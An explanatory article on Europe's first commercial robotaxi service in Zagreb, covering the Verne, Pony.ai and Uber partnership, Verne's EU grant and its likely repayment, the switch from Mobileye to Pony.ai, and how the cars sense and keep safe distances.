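# The Zagreb robotaxi service of Uber, Pony.ai and Verne

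## What was announced, and by whom

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers hail through an app. Companies in the United States and China already run them for paying customers. On 26 March 2026 the American ride-hailing company Uber, the Chinese self-driving developer Pony.ai and the Croatian startup Verne announced a partnership to launch what they called Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. They chose Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, as the first city.

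In their joint press release, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, the companies split the work three ways. Pony.ai supplies the self-driving technology, Verne owns the fleet and runs the service, and Uber offers the rides in its app, as Verne does in its own. Most of the rest of the release described future plans in cautious terms. The companies "plan to collaborate", would "potentially" expand to more European cities, and had "plans to scale to a fleet of thousands of robotaxis" within a few years. So far, they had only begun testing on public roads in Zagreb and preparing to charge fares. The test cars were Arcfox Alpha T5s, electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer BAIC, running Pony.ai's seventh-generation driving system (Gen-7).

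The announcement gave no launch date beyond "soon". The companies declined to name one, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Uber "intends to invest in Verne", but the companies did not say how much. They also gave no fare or fleet size for Zagreb, and did not say whether anyone would sit behind the wheel once customers were paying, an omission InsideEVs pointed out at the time.

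Paid rides began thirteen days later, with a trained operator in the car. In October, Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, counted Uber among the company's existing investors, as Mrazović (2026) reported in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* for the Croatian news agency Hina. This report also gave no figure for the investment.

### The three companies

Verne began as Project 3 Mobility, a venture of Mate Rimac, the Croatian entrepreneur known for electric hypercars. The Recursive's report on the company's 2024 funding round dates the founding to 2019, and Verne counts its work from that year, but Balkan Green Energy News (2024) reports that Rimac's car company launched the project in 2021. The company introduced the name Verne, after the novelist Jules Verne, at a public unveiling in June 2024. Mobileye (2024), whose driving technology Verne then planned to use, listed the founders at the time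 as Rimac and two colleagues from the Rimac Group, Pejković and Adriano Mudri. Mudri had designed the group's Nevera hypercar and became Verne's chief design officer.

Verne's current relationship to the Rimac Group is less clear. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory (2023) called Project 3 Mobility a sister company of the carmaker Rimac Automobili. InsideEVs calls Verne a subsidiary of Rimac Technology, The Next Web (2026) says it spun out of the group, and Mrazović describes it as a company within the group. Verne also has outside investors. The South Korean carmaker Kia is a shareholder, and an investment firm backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund led the 2024 round, which raised €100 million. In October 2026, Pejković put total private investment at more than €150 million and said a considerably larger round would follow.

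By the time it signed the March agreement, Verne had also moved away from its original project, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Croatia approved €179.5 million for that project under its EU-funded recovery plan. The cars now carrying passengers in Zagreb come from another manufacturer and have a steering wheel and pedals. Verne handles fleet operation, permits and customer service, which it calls "the operational layer for autonomous mobility" in the press release, and does not make the computer that drives the cars.

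Pony.ai sells a driving system that it can fit to cars from different manufacturers, and abroad it relies on local partners to run the fleets. James Peng, its chief executive, founded the company in 2016, and it now trades on Nasdaq and the Hong Kong exchange. In its press release of 10 September, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), the company reported paid services with nobody at the wheel in four large Chinese cities. It said its cars had travelled more than 100 million kilometres under computer control, over 40 million of them with no driver. It aimed to have more than 3,500 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2026, up from its April target of 3,000.

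These figures come from Pony.ai itself, and they are the main reason to take the Zagreb plan seriously. Verne had no comparable record. But the driverless services behind the figures run on Chinese streets, among Chinese drivers and under Chinese rules. Only operating in a European city with trams can show whether Pony.ai can run driverless cars there, and how soon. Peng also made a commercial argument in March, saying that Gen-7 cars had reached break-even on "unit economics" in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. That measure counts the income and costs of a single vehicle and leaves out company overheads and research. Pony.ai has another motive for coming to Europe. Chinese self-driving companies are expanding there while they face restrictions in the American market, as Roy (2026) noted in a Euronews report on the partnership.

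Uber brings the customers. It sold its own self-driving unit, ATG, to the American developer Aurora in 2020 and has since relied on partnerships for the technology. The Next Web lists the Chinese developers Momenta and WeRide among its suppliers in other markets, and Movemnt adds the British startup Wayve and the American electric carmaker Rivian. Uber can therefore lose any one supplier and still have robotaxis to offer. Pony.ai does not depend on Uber alone in Europe either, since it has a separate partnership there with Bolt, a rival ride-hailing platform. Verne is more exposed because the March plan relied on one supplier for the self-driving technology and, apart from Verne's own app, one platform for passengers.

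### The basic concepts

In Zagreb, a robotaxi is a self-driving Arcfox Alpha T5 that a customer books in Verne's app or Uber's. The term applies whether or not somebody sits in front. Mehraj (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe*, that a customer who requests an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride may get a robotaxi with a licensed operator on board.

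The automated driving system, here Gen-7, is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. It is distinct from the car, an Arcfox, which comes from a different company. The Arcfox keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so a person can still drive it without the system.

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined area and under set conditions, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere, at any time. The Recursive, in an account of Verne's history, describes Level 4 as driving within "specific, pre-mapped zones" and notes that Verne had once aimed for Level 5. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the system's mapping of Zagreb includes every traffic sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track in the city. A car prepared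 this way may drive well in Zagreb but be unfit to drive in Split.

An automation level such as Level 4 describes what engineers designed a system to do. A Level 4 system keeps that rating even when a person sits in the driver's seat, ready to step in, but a ride with that person on board cannot prove that the car can drive safely without one.

The operating area is the set of streets and conditions in which the system is designed and allowed to drive. When paid rides began, Pony.ai described an area of about 90 square kilometres in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), covering the wider city centre and the airport, with service from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. It did not explain whether the technology or staffing limited the hours. Tests with nobody in the driver's seat have been limited to a much smaller area, starting with a single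 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters and the airport. Pony.ai and Verne want to extend these tests to the whole operating area. In October, Verne spoke of more than 100 kilometres of such routes across the city, at first for its own employees.

A safety operator is a trained person in the car who can take over the driving. During the paid rides, this person watches with hands off the wheel, according to newmobility.news' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026). The companies and the press also call this person an "AV operator", "licensed operator" or "safety monitor".

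A remote operator monitors the car from outside and can advise or instruct it but does not steer it. Matanović (2026) reports in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* that the Zagreb test rides without a safety operator run under remote supervision. Mrazović adds that every car is connected to an operations centre, which allows direct communication if something unforeseen happens. A human may therefore still be paying attention when the driver's seat is empty, but no one can grab the wheel or hit the brake from inside, so the system has to handle the first few seconds of an unforeseen event by itself.

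### Autonomous, driverless, commercial

A ride is autonomous if the system does the driving, even with a safety operator on board. It is driverless if there is no safety operator on board, and commercial if the passenger pays. A driverless ride must also be autonomous, since nobody else is there to drive, but otherwise none of the three terms implies another.

The commercial service opened on 8 April. Members of the public could book and pay for rides in which the system drove and a safety operator watched. Pejković accurately described these that day as "real autonomous rides". Pony.ai's launch announcement did not mention the operator. It did not use the word "driverless" either, so the company made no false claim, but someone who read only that text could easily have assumed the front seat was empty. The Next Web reported the operators' presence the same day.

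In September, Pony.ai and Verne began driverless rides, but only as tests and for invited passengers. The companies called this a step "toward fully driverless commercial operations", which is a fair description because the paid service had safety operators. Matanović's headline, which translates as "From today taxis with nobody at the wheel drive through Zagreb", is accurate, but the public could not hail a driverless one.

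Much of the confusion comes from the word "fully". When Uber's app joined the service in August, the companies advertised autonomous rides and said in the same announcement that they were working toward "fully autonomous" ones, meaning rides without a safety operator. Croatian coverage uses the terms the same way, so a "fully autonomous" service in one article and an "autonomous" service in another may differ only in whether a safety operator is in the car.

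As long as a safety operator rides along, the company running the fleet still pays a person for every car on the road, much as an ordinary taxi firm does, so the fares are weak evidence of whether robotaxis can be cheaper. If that trained person can also correct the system's mistakes, a clean safety record reflects the work of both the person and the system.

Paid driverless rides would answer both points, and Verne plans to offer them to the public in 2027 with a fleet of 30 cars. Under Croatia's road transport law, the service needs the city's approval, and the city must first regulate how the vehicles may use its streets, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*. In early December, the city was preparing the necessary change to its traffic rules, Antunović (2026) reported in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*.

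The short proposal would admit fully automated vehicles wherever motor vehicles may drive. It would apply to every operator, with no special treatment for Verne. According to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026), it does not cap the number of vehicles or restrict them to particular streets or districts. It also sets no date from which paid driverless rides could begin. The rule change is only one of the conditions for those rides, and it was still a proposal on 3 December.

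### Dates

- **26 March 2026:** Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announce the partnership; road tests are under way in Zagreb.
- **8 April 2026:** Paid rides open to the public in Verne's app, with a safety operator in the car.
- **19 August 2026:** Uber's app begins to offer the rides, still with a safety operator.
- **10 September 2026:** Driverless test rides begin on the airport route, for invited passengers only.
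- **3 December 2026:** Driverless rides are still in testing, and the city's proposed rule change awaits adoption.

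## Verne's earlier promises and the EU grant

The 2021 plan was to have robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals driving in Zagreb by 2024. Paid rides began two years late, in cars with a steering wheel and pedals. By then, Verne had announced its own car and a factory, and Croatia had set aside €179.5 million in public money for the project.

| When | What was promised or expected | What happened |
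|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals in Zagreb by 2024 | No service opened in 2024 |
| January 2024 | A concept car that year and a production version in service by 2026 | Verne showed the car in June 2024, but the paid service uses a different one |
| June 2024 | A factory in Lučko, near Zagreb | The cars carrying passengers come from BAIC |
| Late 2025 | A commercial service in spring 2026 | Paid rides began on 8 April 2026, with safety operators |
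| December 2025 | 100 robotaxis in Zagreb during 2026 | The fleet had about ten cars in May 2026 |

### The two-seat car

The original date had slipped well before the public saw a vehicle. In January 2024, *Electric hypercar-maker Rimac to develop robotaxis* (Mahoney, 2024) reported that Project 3 Mobility, as Verne was then called, would show a concept that year and have a production version in service by 2026. The company unveiled its vehicle that June, in line with that timetable.

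The presentation took place at the Rimac campus outside Zagreb. Guests included Prime Minister Andrej Plenković, the transport minister, investors and representatives of other cities (Simmonds, 2024, *Rimac Robotaxi to be “Cheaper Than Uber and Bolt”*). Mate Rimac tried twice to call the car to the stage with the app, but it never came (Simmonds, 2024, *Mate Rimac Explains How Verne Robotaxis Were Developed*). He blamed "the effect of the presentation", according to Lider's *Rimac’s Robotaxi* (2024).

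One failed call is poor evidence of how well a car drives, since the fault could have been in the app, the connection or the staging. But the audience left without seeing the car complete the only task Rimac had given it.

The car was a small, fairly luxurious two-seater. Domus' *Rimac to launch the Verne self-dricing robotaxi in Europe in 2026* (2024) described it as a Level 4 vehicle, which matters for the grant. A factory was already under construction in Lučko, and the rides were supposed to cost less than Uber's or Bolt's.

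By late 2025 Verne had built and tested all 60 of its "verification prototypes", according to Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested*. Engineers use such vehicles to check a design before production starts. Simmonds (2025) reported in *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?* that the transport ministry had confirmed both the number and the tests.

A verified prototype is not yet a working taxi, though. For series production, Verne would also need type approval, the official certification that a model may be sold and registered.

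The same December report mentioned 100 robotaxis in Zagreb in 2026. *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (Simmonds, 2026) put the fleet at about ten Arcfox Alpha T5s in May, a month after paid rides began. Verne's plan for public driverless rides in 2027 involves only 30 cars.

The paid service does not use the two-seater, and it is unclear whether Verne still plans to produce it. The service has so far run with a safety operator, who could hardly take over in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The Arcfox has these controls, so it can carry paying passengers while the driving system is still being proven. The two-seater would be useful only once driverless rides are allowed and the system is good enough to provide them.

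### What the grant was for

The grant first needed the European Commission's approval, as large subsidies from EU countries to individual companies generally do. The Commission approved the €179.5 million on 25 May 2023, according to *EU approves €179.5mn aid for Rimac Automobili's robo-taxi project* (Kadyrzhanova, 2023). The money was for a transport service using fully autonomous electric vehicles, which would be tested in Zagreb and expanded to other European cities if the trial went well. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory explained that the robotaxis were part of a larger scheme in which people would combine several kinds of transport through one platform.

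Kadyrzhanova wrote that part of the funding would come from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. According to Croatian reports, the whole sum falls under the national recovery plan, which that fund finances.

The funded project's title translates as "Research, development and production of new mobility vehicles and supporting infrastructure". The official documentation called for a "fully autonomous electric vehicle of the fifth level of autonomy" as its main result, according to Index.hr's *Gotovo je. Propao je projekt robotaksija, Rimac mora vratiti desetke milijuna eura*, published on 28 August 2026.

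That requirement was very ambitious. Level 5 puts no limits on where or when the car can drive, and, as Index.hr pointed out, the most advanced robotaxi services in the world are Level 4. Domus described Verne's own two-seater as Level 4 too. If that is correct, the car would have fallen short of the main result in the contract even if Verne had launched it on time and exactly as presented.

There were other targets as well. In a statement on 1 September 2026, carried by Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026), the company listed those the authorities still had to assess:

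- 50,000 free vouchers for people with disabilities, for rides in fully autonomous vehicles
- the production of fully autonomous electric vehicles adapted to these passengers' needs
- specialised infrastructure, in place and operating

When the project ended on 30 August, even the driverless test rides had not begun. Verne could in principle have issued vouchers for future use, but their holders could not have travelled without a safety operator then.

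### What changed, and what did not

Croatia amended and extended the contract several times, according to Index.hr. The last addendum, from April 2026, gave Verne until the end of August. Glas Slavonije reported that on 8 April the authorities approved Verne's request for more time to finish the vehicle that the grant was supposed to produce. Paid rides began the same day, in another manufacturer's cars.

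When the parties signed the addendum for the extension, the transport ministry stressed that the contract still required a Level 5 vehicle. This is evidence against the idea that Croatia had quietly accepted the Zagreb service as a substitute.

Verne can nevertheless point to official confirmation that part of the project succeeded. In December 2025, the ministry confirmed that the company had delivered the 60 tested prototypes. This was one of the conditions for the eighth instalment of the recovery money, which the Commission pays Croatia as the country meets agreed milestones. Meeting that condition did not settle Verne's own entitlement, which depends on a separate review by SAFU, the Croatian agency that contracts and checks EU-funded projects. SAFU looks at the company's costs and at whether it delivered what the contract required.

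### How the advance works

The company received €89.7 million in July 2023, half of the approved grant, before it had shown SAFU what it would spend the money on. To keep such an advance, a company has to document its spending. SAFU decides which costs are eligible and counts them against the advance.

By the end of September 2026 Verne had justified only €8.77 million in this way, according to Novi list's *Rimčev Verne ne traži nadoknadu troškova za robotaksije. Morat će vratiti milijune* (2026). That is just under a tenth of the advance, after more than three years. Verne may have spent more on robotaxis, because the figure excludes costs that it never submitted or that SAFU did not accept.

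Verne had 30 days from the end of the project to submit its final claim and report, and could still justify the rest of the advance in that time. SAFU would then review the documentation to determine how far the company had met its obligations and which costs were eligible, according to Večernji.hr's *Verne ima 30 dana za pravdanje isplaćenih sredstava i predaju završnog zahtjeva*.

If SAFU terminates the contract, the company must return the money it received. Depending on the circumstances, the agency can instead apply a "financial correction", which reduces the grant without cancelling the contract. 24sata's *Safu se oglasio o robotaksijima* described both possibilities and reported that the agency could not yet determine the exact amount.

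### How much Verne has to repay

Verne submitted its final claim on 29 September, the last day allowed, and asked for no costs. Croatian public television (HRT) reported that day in *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) that the company would return the full €89.7 million. HRT based this on SAFU's interpretation that Verne would give back everything it had received because it had requested no further money.

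Other reports were less definite. SAFU confirmed to the news agency Hina that the claim contained no costs, and Novi list referred only to "millions" to be returned in its headline. Novi list also linked to an Index.hr story that put the repayment at more than €80 million.

The two figures probably differ because one excludes the €8.77 million in costs that Verne had already justified. Subtracting those costs from the advance leaves about €80.9 million. Verne would owe roughly that amount if SAFU lets the costs stand, or the whole advance if the agency decides that the missing Level 5 vehicle invalidates them too. In August, Index.hr's sources disagreed on whether justified costs would reduce the repayment.

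The day after HRT's report, SAFU was still checking what Verne had achieved and how much of the advance it might have to return, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova*. On 13 October, Verne was still offering to repay the €89.7 million "if needed", according to the headline of tportal's *Verne u Zagreb uvodi poptuno autonomnu vožnju* (2026). HRT may be right about the amount, but it reported the matter as settled before SAFU had decided.

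No decision by SAFU or payment by Verne appears to have become public by early December. Verne will very likely have to return most of the advance, since the deadline for justifying it has passed and the company submitted no further costs. The exact amount and date of repayment are unknown.

Repaying €80 million to €90 million would cost Verne the equivalent of more than half of the roughly €150 million that private investors had put in. The financial strain would depend on how much of the advance it still has. The larger funding round that Pejković announced in October could help, although new investors may not want their money used to repay an old grant.

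### The argument over public money

Doubts about the subsidy date back to the day the car was unveiled, when DeMattia (2024) raised the possibility of a "tax-funded bust" in *Rimac’s Robotaxi Looks Awesome*. Index.hr has been the most persistent critic in Croatia, having warned for years that Verne could not deliver a Level 5 vehicle by the agreed deadlines.

In August 2026 Index.hr reporter Ilko Ćimić wrote that the project had failed. Several unnamed sources had told the outlet that, in recent exchanges with state bodies, the company could not prove that it had built a vehicle meeting the conditions. The transport ministry replied only that it expected the contract to end and the company to provide evidence that it had done the work. Verne had not answered the outlet's questions for months. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but the final claim a month later fits their account, because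 a company with proof of the required vehicle would have had good reason to submit the costs of developing it.

Verne may instead have spent heavily on work that did not qualify, or decided that returning the money was simpler than defending each invoice. The empty claim shows that Verne gave up trying to justify the rest of the advance, but not why.

Index.hr also objects that the state in effect gave a private company an interest-free loan. This criticism holds even if Verne repays all the money. At an interest rate of 3%, borrowing €89.7 million from July 2023 to September 2026 would have cost about €8.5 million. A bank would probably have charged a young company with no finished product much more, or might have refused to lend to it.

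If Croatia recovers any of the grant, the money may come too late to pay for another project under the same recovery plan. Countries had until 31 August 2026 to complete the reforms and milestones in their plans. Finance Minister Tomislav Ćorić said this deadline left him uncertain how much room Croatia had to redirect recovered funds, according to IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026). Ćorić admitted he did not know the details but called the broader idea of autonomous vehicles, a research centre and production "worthy of every possible praise".

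The company says in its defence that it did much of the work. In its September statement, it noted that the authorities had verified the prototypes and tests, that Croatia had adopted rules on autonomous driving, and that private investors had contributed more than €140 million. It also offered to return the advance if the evaluation found that it had not fully met its obligations.

The prototypes are the strongest item on that list, because the ministry confirmed them. The rules may have been a goal of the project, but passing them was the state's job. Private investors also put in money, so the public did not carry the whole risk. By Verne's own figures, though, the advance made up nearly two-fifths of the roughly €230 million that the company had received from the two sources.

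Verne also runs a robotaxi service that people in Zagreb can book, and most European cities have no such service. This is good evidence that the company can run a fleet, but much weaker evidence that the grant achieved its purpose, because Verne didn't develop the cars or their self-driving system.

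## Why the cars run on Pony.ai and not Mobileye

Verne originally planned to get its automated driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli company best known for the cameras and chips behind driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. The two companies tested that system in Zagreb from June 2024. Around the end of 2025 Verne made a deal with Pony.ai instead, and it does not appear to have explained the change publicly. The most likely reason is that Pony.ai could supply a finished car in time for the launch Verne had promised for 2026.

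### The plan with Mobileye

Mobileye (2024) announced the partnership on 13 February 2024, with tests in Zagreb planned for that year and a launch for 2026. Pejković called the collaboration "a cornerstone" of the company's plans. At the unveiling of the two-seat car that June, Mobileye said the vehicle would have its Mobileye Drive system, along with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

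Verne was developing the car solely for autonomous driving, and its design included Mobileye's system, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac presents Verne* (2024). The system would have made the car Level 4, according to Automotive News Europe's *Rimac's Verne robotaxi to target Germany, U.K. after 2026 launch in Croatia* (2024). That was one level below what the EU grant required.

Road tests with safety drivers began the same month. *Rimac's Verne Robotaxis Begin Test Drives in Zagreb* (Simmonds, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the cars had driven through the city centre, Novi Zagreb and the airport, covering about 90 square kilometres. Mapping the whole city had taken more than 500 hours and 11,700 kilometres of driving. At the start of 2025 Verne added its own software to the tests: an app for ordering rides and a portal for monitoring the fleet. Pejković planned to add cars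 and expand the tests that autumn, still with safety drivers and private money.

Pony.ai gave the same figure, about 90 square kilometres, for the operating area when paid rides began a year later, so Verne had probably chosen roughly where to operate before it chose Pony.ai. The earlier tests also show that Mobileye's system could handle Zagreb traffic with a person ready to take over. How often that person had to take over is not publicly known, so nobody outside the two companies can say how close the system was to driving unsupervised.

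### How Mobileye Drive works

Mobileye Drive has two separate perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings, so if the cameras miss a pedestrian in low sun, the radar and lidar may still detect them. Mobileye calls this "True Redundancy". Many other developers instead merge the data from all their sensors into a single picture.

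This design is appealing because it could make safety easier to test. Suppose each system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the mistakes are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then feasibly test each system to the lower standard instead of observing the combined system for 100 million hours. But heavy rain or an oddly shaped obstacle could confuse both systems at once, and joint failures would then be more frequent than this estimate. The engineers also have to decide what the car should do when the two systems disagree, because a car that brakes at every false alarm is unpleasant to ride in and can be dangerous for drivers behind it.

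A sample configuration on Mobileye's website has 13 cameras, including a narrow forward-facing camera and four that cover the car's immediate surroundings. The system also uses maps that Mobileye compiles from data collected by many vehicles. The maps show each road's layout and how people usually drive on it.

Once the car has located the vehicles around it, it must calculate how close it can safely get to them. Mobileye uses a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following another car, cutting in, giving way and driving with a blocked view.

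The rule for following assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance *d* is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

- *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *t* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest possible acceleration during that time
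- *b* is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply
- *B* is the hardest braking the front car can manage

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 14.06 metres. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 7.75 metres before braking, reaches 16 metres per second, and needs another 32 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres. With a response time of one second, it would be about 38 metres.

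These values are illustrative, and choosing them is a large part of the problem. If engineers assume that the car in front will brake less sharply, the required gap shrinks, but a real emergency stop may then be sharper than they assumed. If they are very cautious, the car will leave gaps that other drivers keep filling. The formula also cannot keep a safe distance from a car that neither perception system has detected.

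### When Verne changed supplier

In March 2025 Pejković was still planning larger tests for the autumn, and Simmonds described Mobileye as Verne's technology partner. By the end of that year Verne had made its deal with Pony.ai and Uber, according to Index.hr's *Je li Rimčev debakl s robotaksijima neuspjeh ili prevara?*. Verne therefore probably chose Pony.ai over Mobileye between those dates. Around December 2025, at about the time of the deal, Mate Rimac was still showing off the two-seater, presenting 61 prototypes parked on a lot, as Juurikas (2026) recalled in *Europe* for the trade site EVwire.

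The deal became public on 26 March 2026. The companies' announcement did not mention Mobileye, as the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy pointed out in *Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?* Juurikas had a "gut feeling" that Verne was dropping Mobileye but found no official information. Verne, Rimac, Mobileye and Pony.ai do not appear to have given a fuller explanation by early December. Mobileye and Pony.ai are both listed companies, so their regulatory filings may contain more.

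Pejković came closest to giving a reason on the day of the announcement. "Europe needs autonomous mobility that can move from testing to a real service," he said, as quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International. By then, Mobileye's system had been associated with tests in Zagreb for nearly two years, so he may have been politely referring to it, but this could just as easily be a chief executive's standard launch remark.

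In *From China to Europe*, an interview on Pony.ai's blog, Peng said the company wanted to come to Croatia because of its position between Central, Eastern and Southern Europe and its many tourists, who might also use robotaxis. He also said local partners help with access to the market. That makes Verne useful to Pony.ai, but it doesn't explain why Verne needed a new supplier.

### The likely reasons

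Any account of Verne's motives is therefore an inference from what it needed and what each supplier could offer.

Verne was testing a driving system but had no car of its own in which it could carry customers. Pejković said in March 2025 that its prototypes were "not intended for end users". They were for evaluating components, with safety drivers present. Better software from Mobileye would not have solved this. Pony.ai could provide a complete car, the Arcfox with Gen-7 already built in, and paid rides began only a few months after the deal. Verne had been promising a 2026 launch since early 2024. "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did," Pejković said in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*.

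Mobileye's technology was also going into other manufacturers' vehicles, so Verne did not necessarily have to leave Mobileye to get a different car. According to Mobileye, the Oslo-area public transport company Ruter and the Danish operator Holo chose a service in December 2025 from Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA that uses the electric ID. Buzz van with Mobileye Drive. It is not known whether Verne could have obtained such vans for a spring launch, or wanted to depend on a company that also runs mobility services. Juurikas speculated that without Pony.ai and Uber, Verne would very likely have turned to the Chinese company Baidu and the American ride-hailing company Lyft. That would also have meant buying a finished robotaxi.

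**Pony.ai's system was already carrying paying passengers.** The company had a large commercial business in China before it came to Zagreb, according to Croatia Week. Its robotaxis brought in $12.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost eight times as much as a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). The company as a whole still had an operating loss of $65.7 million that quarter, so these figures are better evidence of demand than of a secure business.

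Mobileye was at an earlier stage than Pony.ai as a robotaxi operator. In June 2026, about half a year after Verne chose Pony.ai, Mobileye (2026) announced plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027. It would start with about 100 vehicles and test how the business works under "fully driverless conditions". Mobileye said its driving system was still "being integrated into partner programs".

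This difference probably mattered to Verne, though less at the launch than later. The paid service in Zagreb opened with safety operators, and Mobileye's system had already driven there under similar supervision. Pony.ai's experience matters more for removing the operators, which the two companies began testing five months after the launch.

The newsletter Road to Autonomy suspected that EU money forced the announcement. The grant project was due to end on 31 March 2026, five days after the announcement, and Verne risked having to repay the advance. The newsletter pointed out that the project documents called for both autonomous driving technology, which Pony.ai provided, and a mobility platform, which Uber provided.

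Pejković's view of the grant somewhat supports this theory. In July 2024 he told Index.hr that it was wrong to treat Level 5 as the basis for the funding, because the company had promised an autonomous service in Zagreb. If he believed that, he had good reason to get a service running by any available means.

But Index.hr reported that even the extended contract required a Level 5 vehicle, which the Arcfox is not. Verne later told Index.hr that the paid service was privately funded and separate from the EU project. It also submitted no new costs in its final claim. The deadline cannot explain a preference for Pony.ai's technology, since Mobileye's was also Level 4. It may have hurried Verne, which would have favoured whichever supplier had a finished car, and it may also have affected the date of the announcement.

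**Mobileye's other customers.** Verne was a small customer compared with Volkswagen and the truck maker MAN, which Mobileye lists among the manufacturers integrating its system. Mobileye may have given them priority, but there is no direct evidence that it delayed Verne's project or withdrew from it, and in June 2026 it said it remained committed to supplying other companies. Mobileye's American venture is also unlikely to have caused the switch, because Mobileye announced it only after Verne had signed with Pony.ai.

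Money from Uber may have made the new arrangement more attractive. Juurikas thought the planned investment was either a condition for Verne's next funding round or a partial replacement for it. But Uber did not have to insist on Pony.ai, since Mobileye also lists Uber as a customer.

The need for a complete car is the most convincing of these explanations, and Pony.ai's driverless experience probably strengthened the case. The grant may have added urgency. There is little evidence for the theory about Mobileye's other customers beyond the difference in size.

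### What Verne gained and gave up

Verne launched a service in the year it had promised, with a supplier that had already run cars without safety operators. It also kept the parts of the business that do not depend on who makes the driving system, including obtaining European approvals. That work gives Verne some influence in the partnership because, as Juurikas noted, Pony.ai needs those approvals to expand in Europe.

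Verne has also kept some influence over the cabin. In the cars used for driverless tests, a large display, a touchscreen console and extra storage replace the front passenger seat, according to EVwire. Pejković called this "our custom interior layout". It keeps a little of the two-seater's living-room feel, although another company designed the car.

By switching to Pony.ai, Verne lost much of what had made it unusual. It had planned to design its own robotaxi, build it near Zagreb and export it. The factory in Lučko was to cover 28,500 square metres and create up to 400 jobs, and builders had finished its basic structure by March 2025, but the Zagreb service uses nothing made there. Verne also spent at least nine months testing Mobileye's driving system, which its customers have never used. Verne could reuse its ride-ordering software and knowledge of the city with the new cars, but the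 results from Mobileye's system do little to show that Pony.ai's is safe.

Mobileye may still have a role in the two-seater, though neither company has confirmed one. In August 2026, Mobileye's website still listed Verne both as a manufacturer integrating its system and as an operator using it for customers, but the page is out of date and therefore poor evidence of a current partnership. Verne's customers ride in cars driven by Pony.ai's system, and the page gives the number of vehicles with Mobileye technology as "150+ million", while Mobileye's June announcement puts it above 230 million.

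Unnamed sources told Juurikas in March that the two-seater was still "the end goal", and EVwire repeated this when paid rides began in April. If Verne builds the two-seater, the company could return to Mobileye, install Pony.ai's system or choose another supplier. Juurikas thought the American chipmaker Nvidia was a possibility. The car was designed to use Mobileye Drive, so replacing Mobileye would mean reworking at least the sensors and computers and then testing the car again.

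## How the Pony.ai car drives itself

Like other automated driving systems, Gen-7 measures the car's surroundings, works out what is there, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Then it adjusts the steering, motor and brakes. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

Almost all public information about how the car drives itself comes from Pony.ai. The fullest description is in the company's annual report for 2025, released in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). Investors can sue a listed company over false statements in its annual report, so the report is a better source than an advertisement. But it covers Gen-7 in general, and the companies have released few details about the cars in Zagreb.

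### Sensors

The annual report lists 34 sensors of six kinds:

| Sensor | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 9 | Builds a three-dimensional image of the surroundings, from the roof and sides |
| Camera | 14 | Covers every direction around the car |
| Radar | 4 | Measures distance and speed with radio waves, from the front, back and rear corners |
| Microphone | 4 | Picks up sounds, probably including sirens |
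| Water sensor | 2 | Detects deep water on the road |
| Collision sensor set | 1 | Detects an impact |

Gasgoo (2025), a news site for the Chinese car industry, gave the same total for the Arcfox Alpha T5, so the Zagreb cars probably carry this set too.

The different kinds of sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. A camera can read a traffic light but works poorly in the dark. Lidar works at night and measures shapes precisely, though fog and heavy rain scatter its laser light. Radar is least affected by bad weather but gives a much coarser picture. Gen-7 merges the data from all of them, whereas Mobileye's system keeps the camera data separate from the radar and lidar data.

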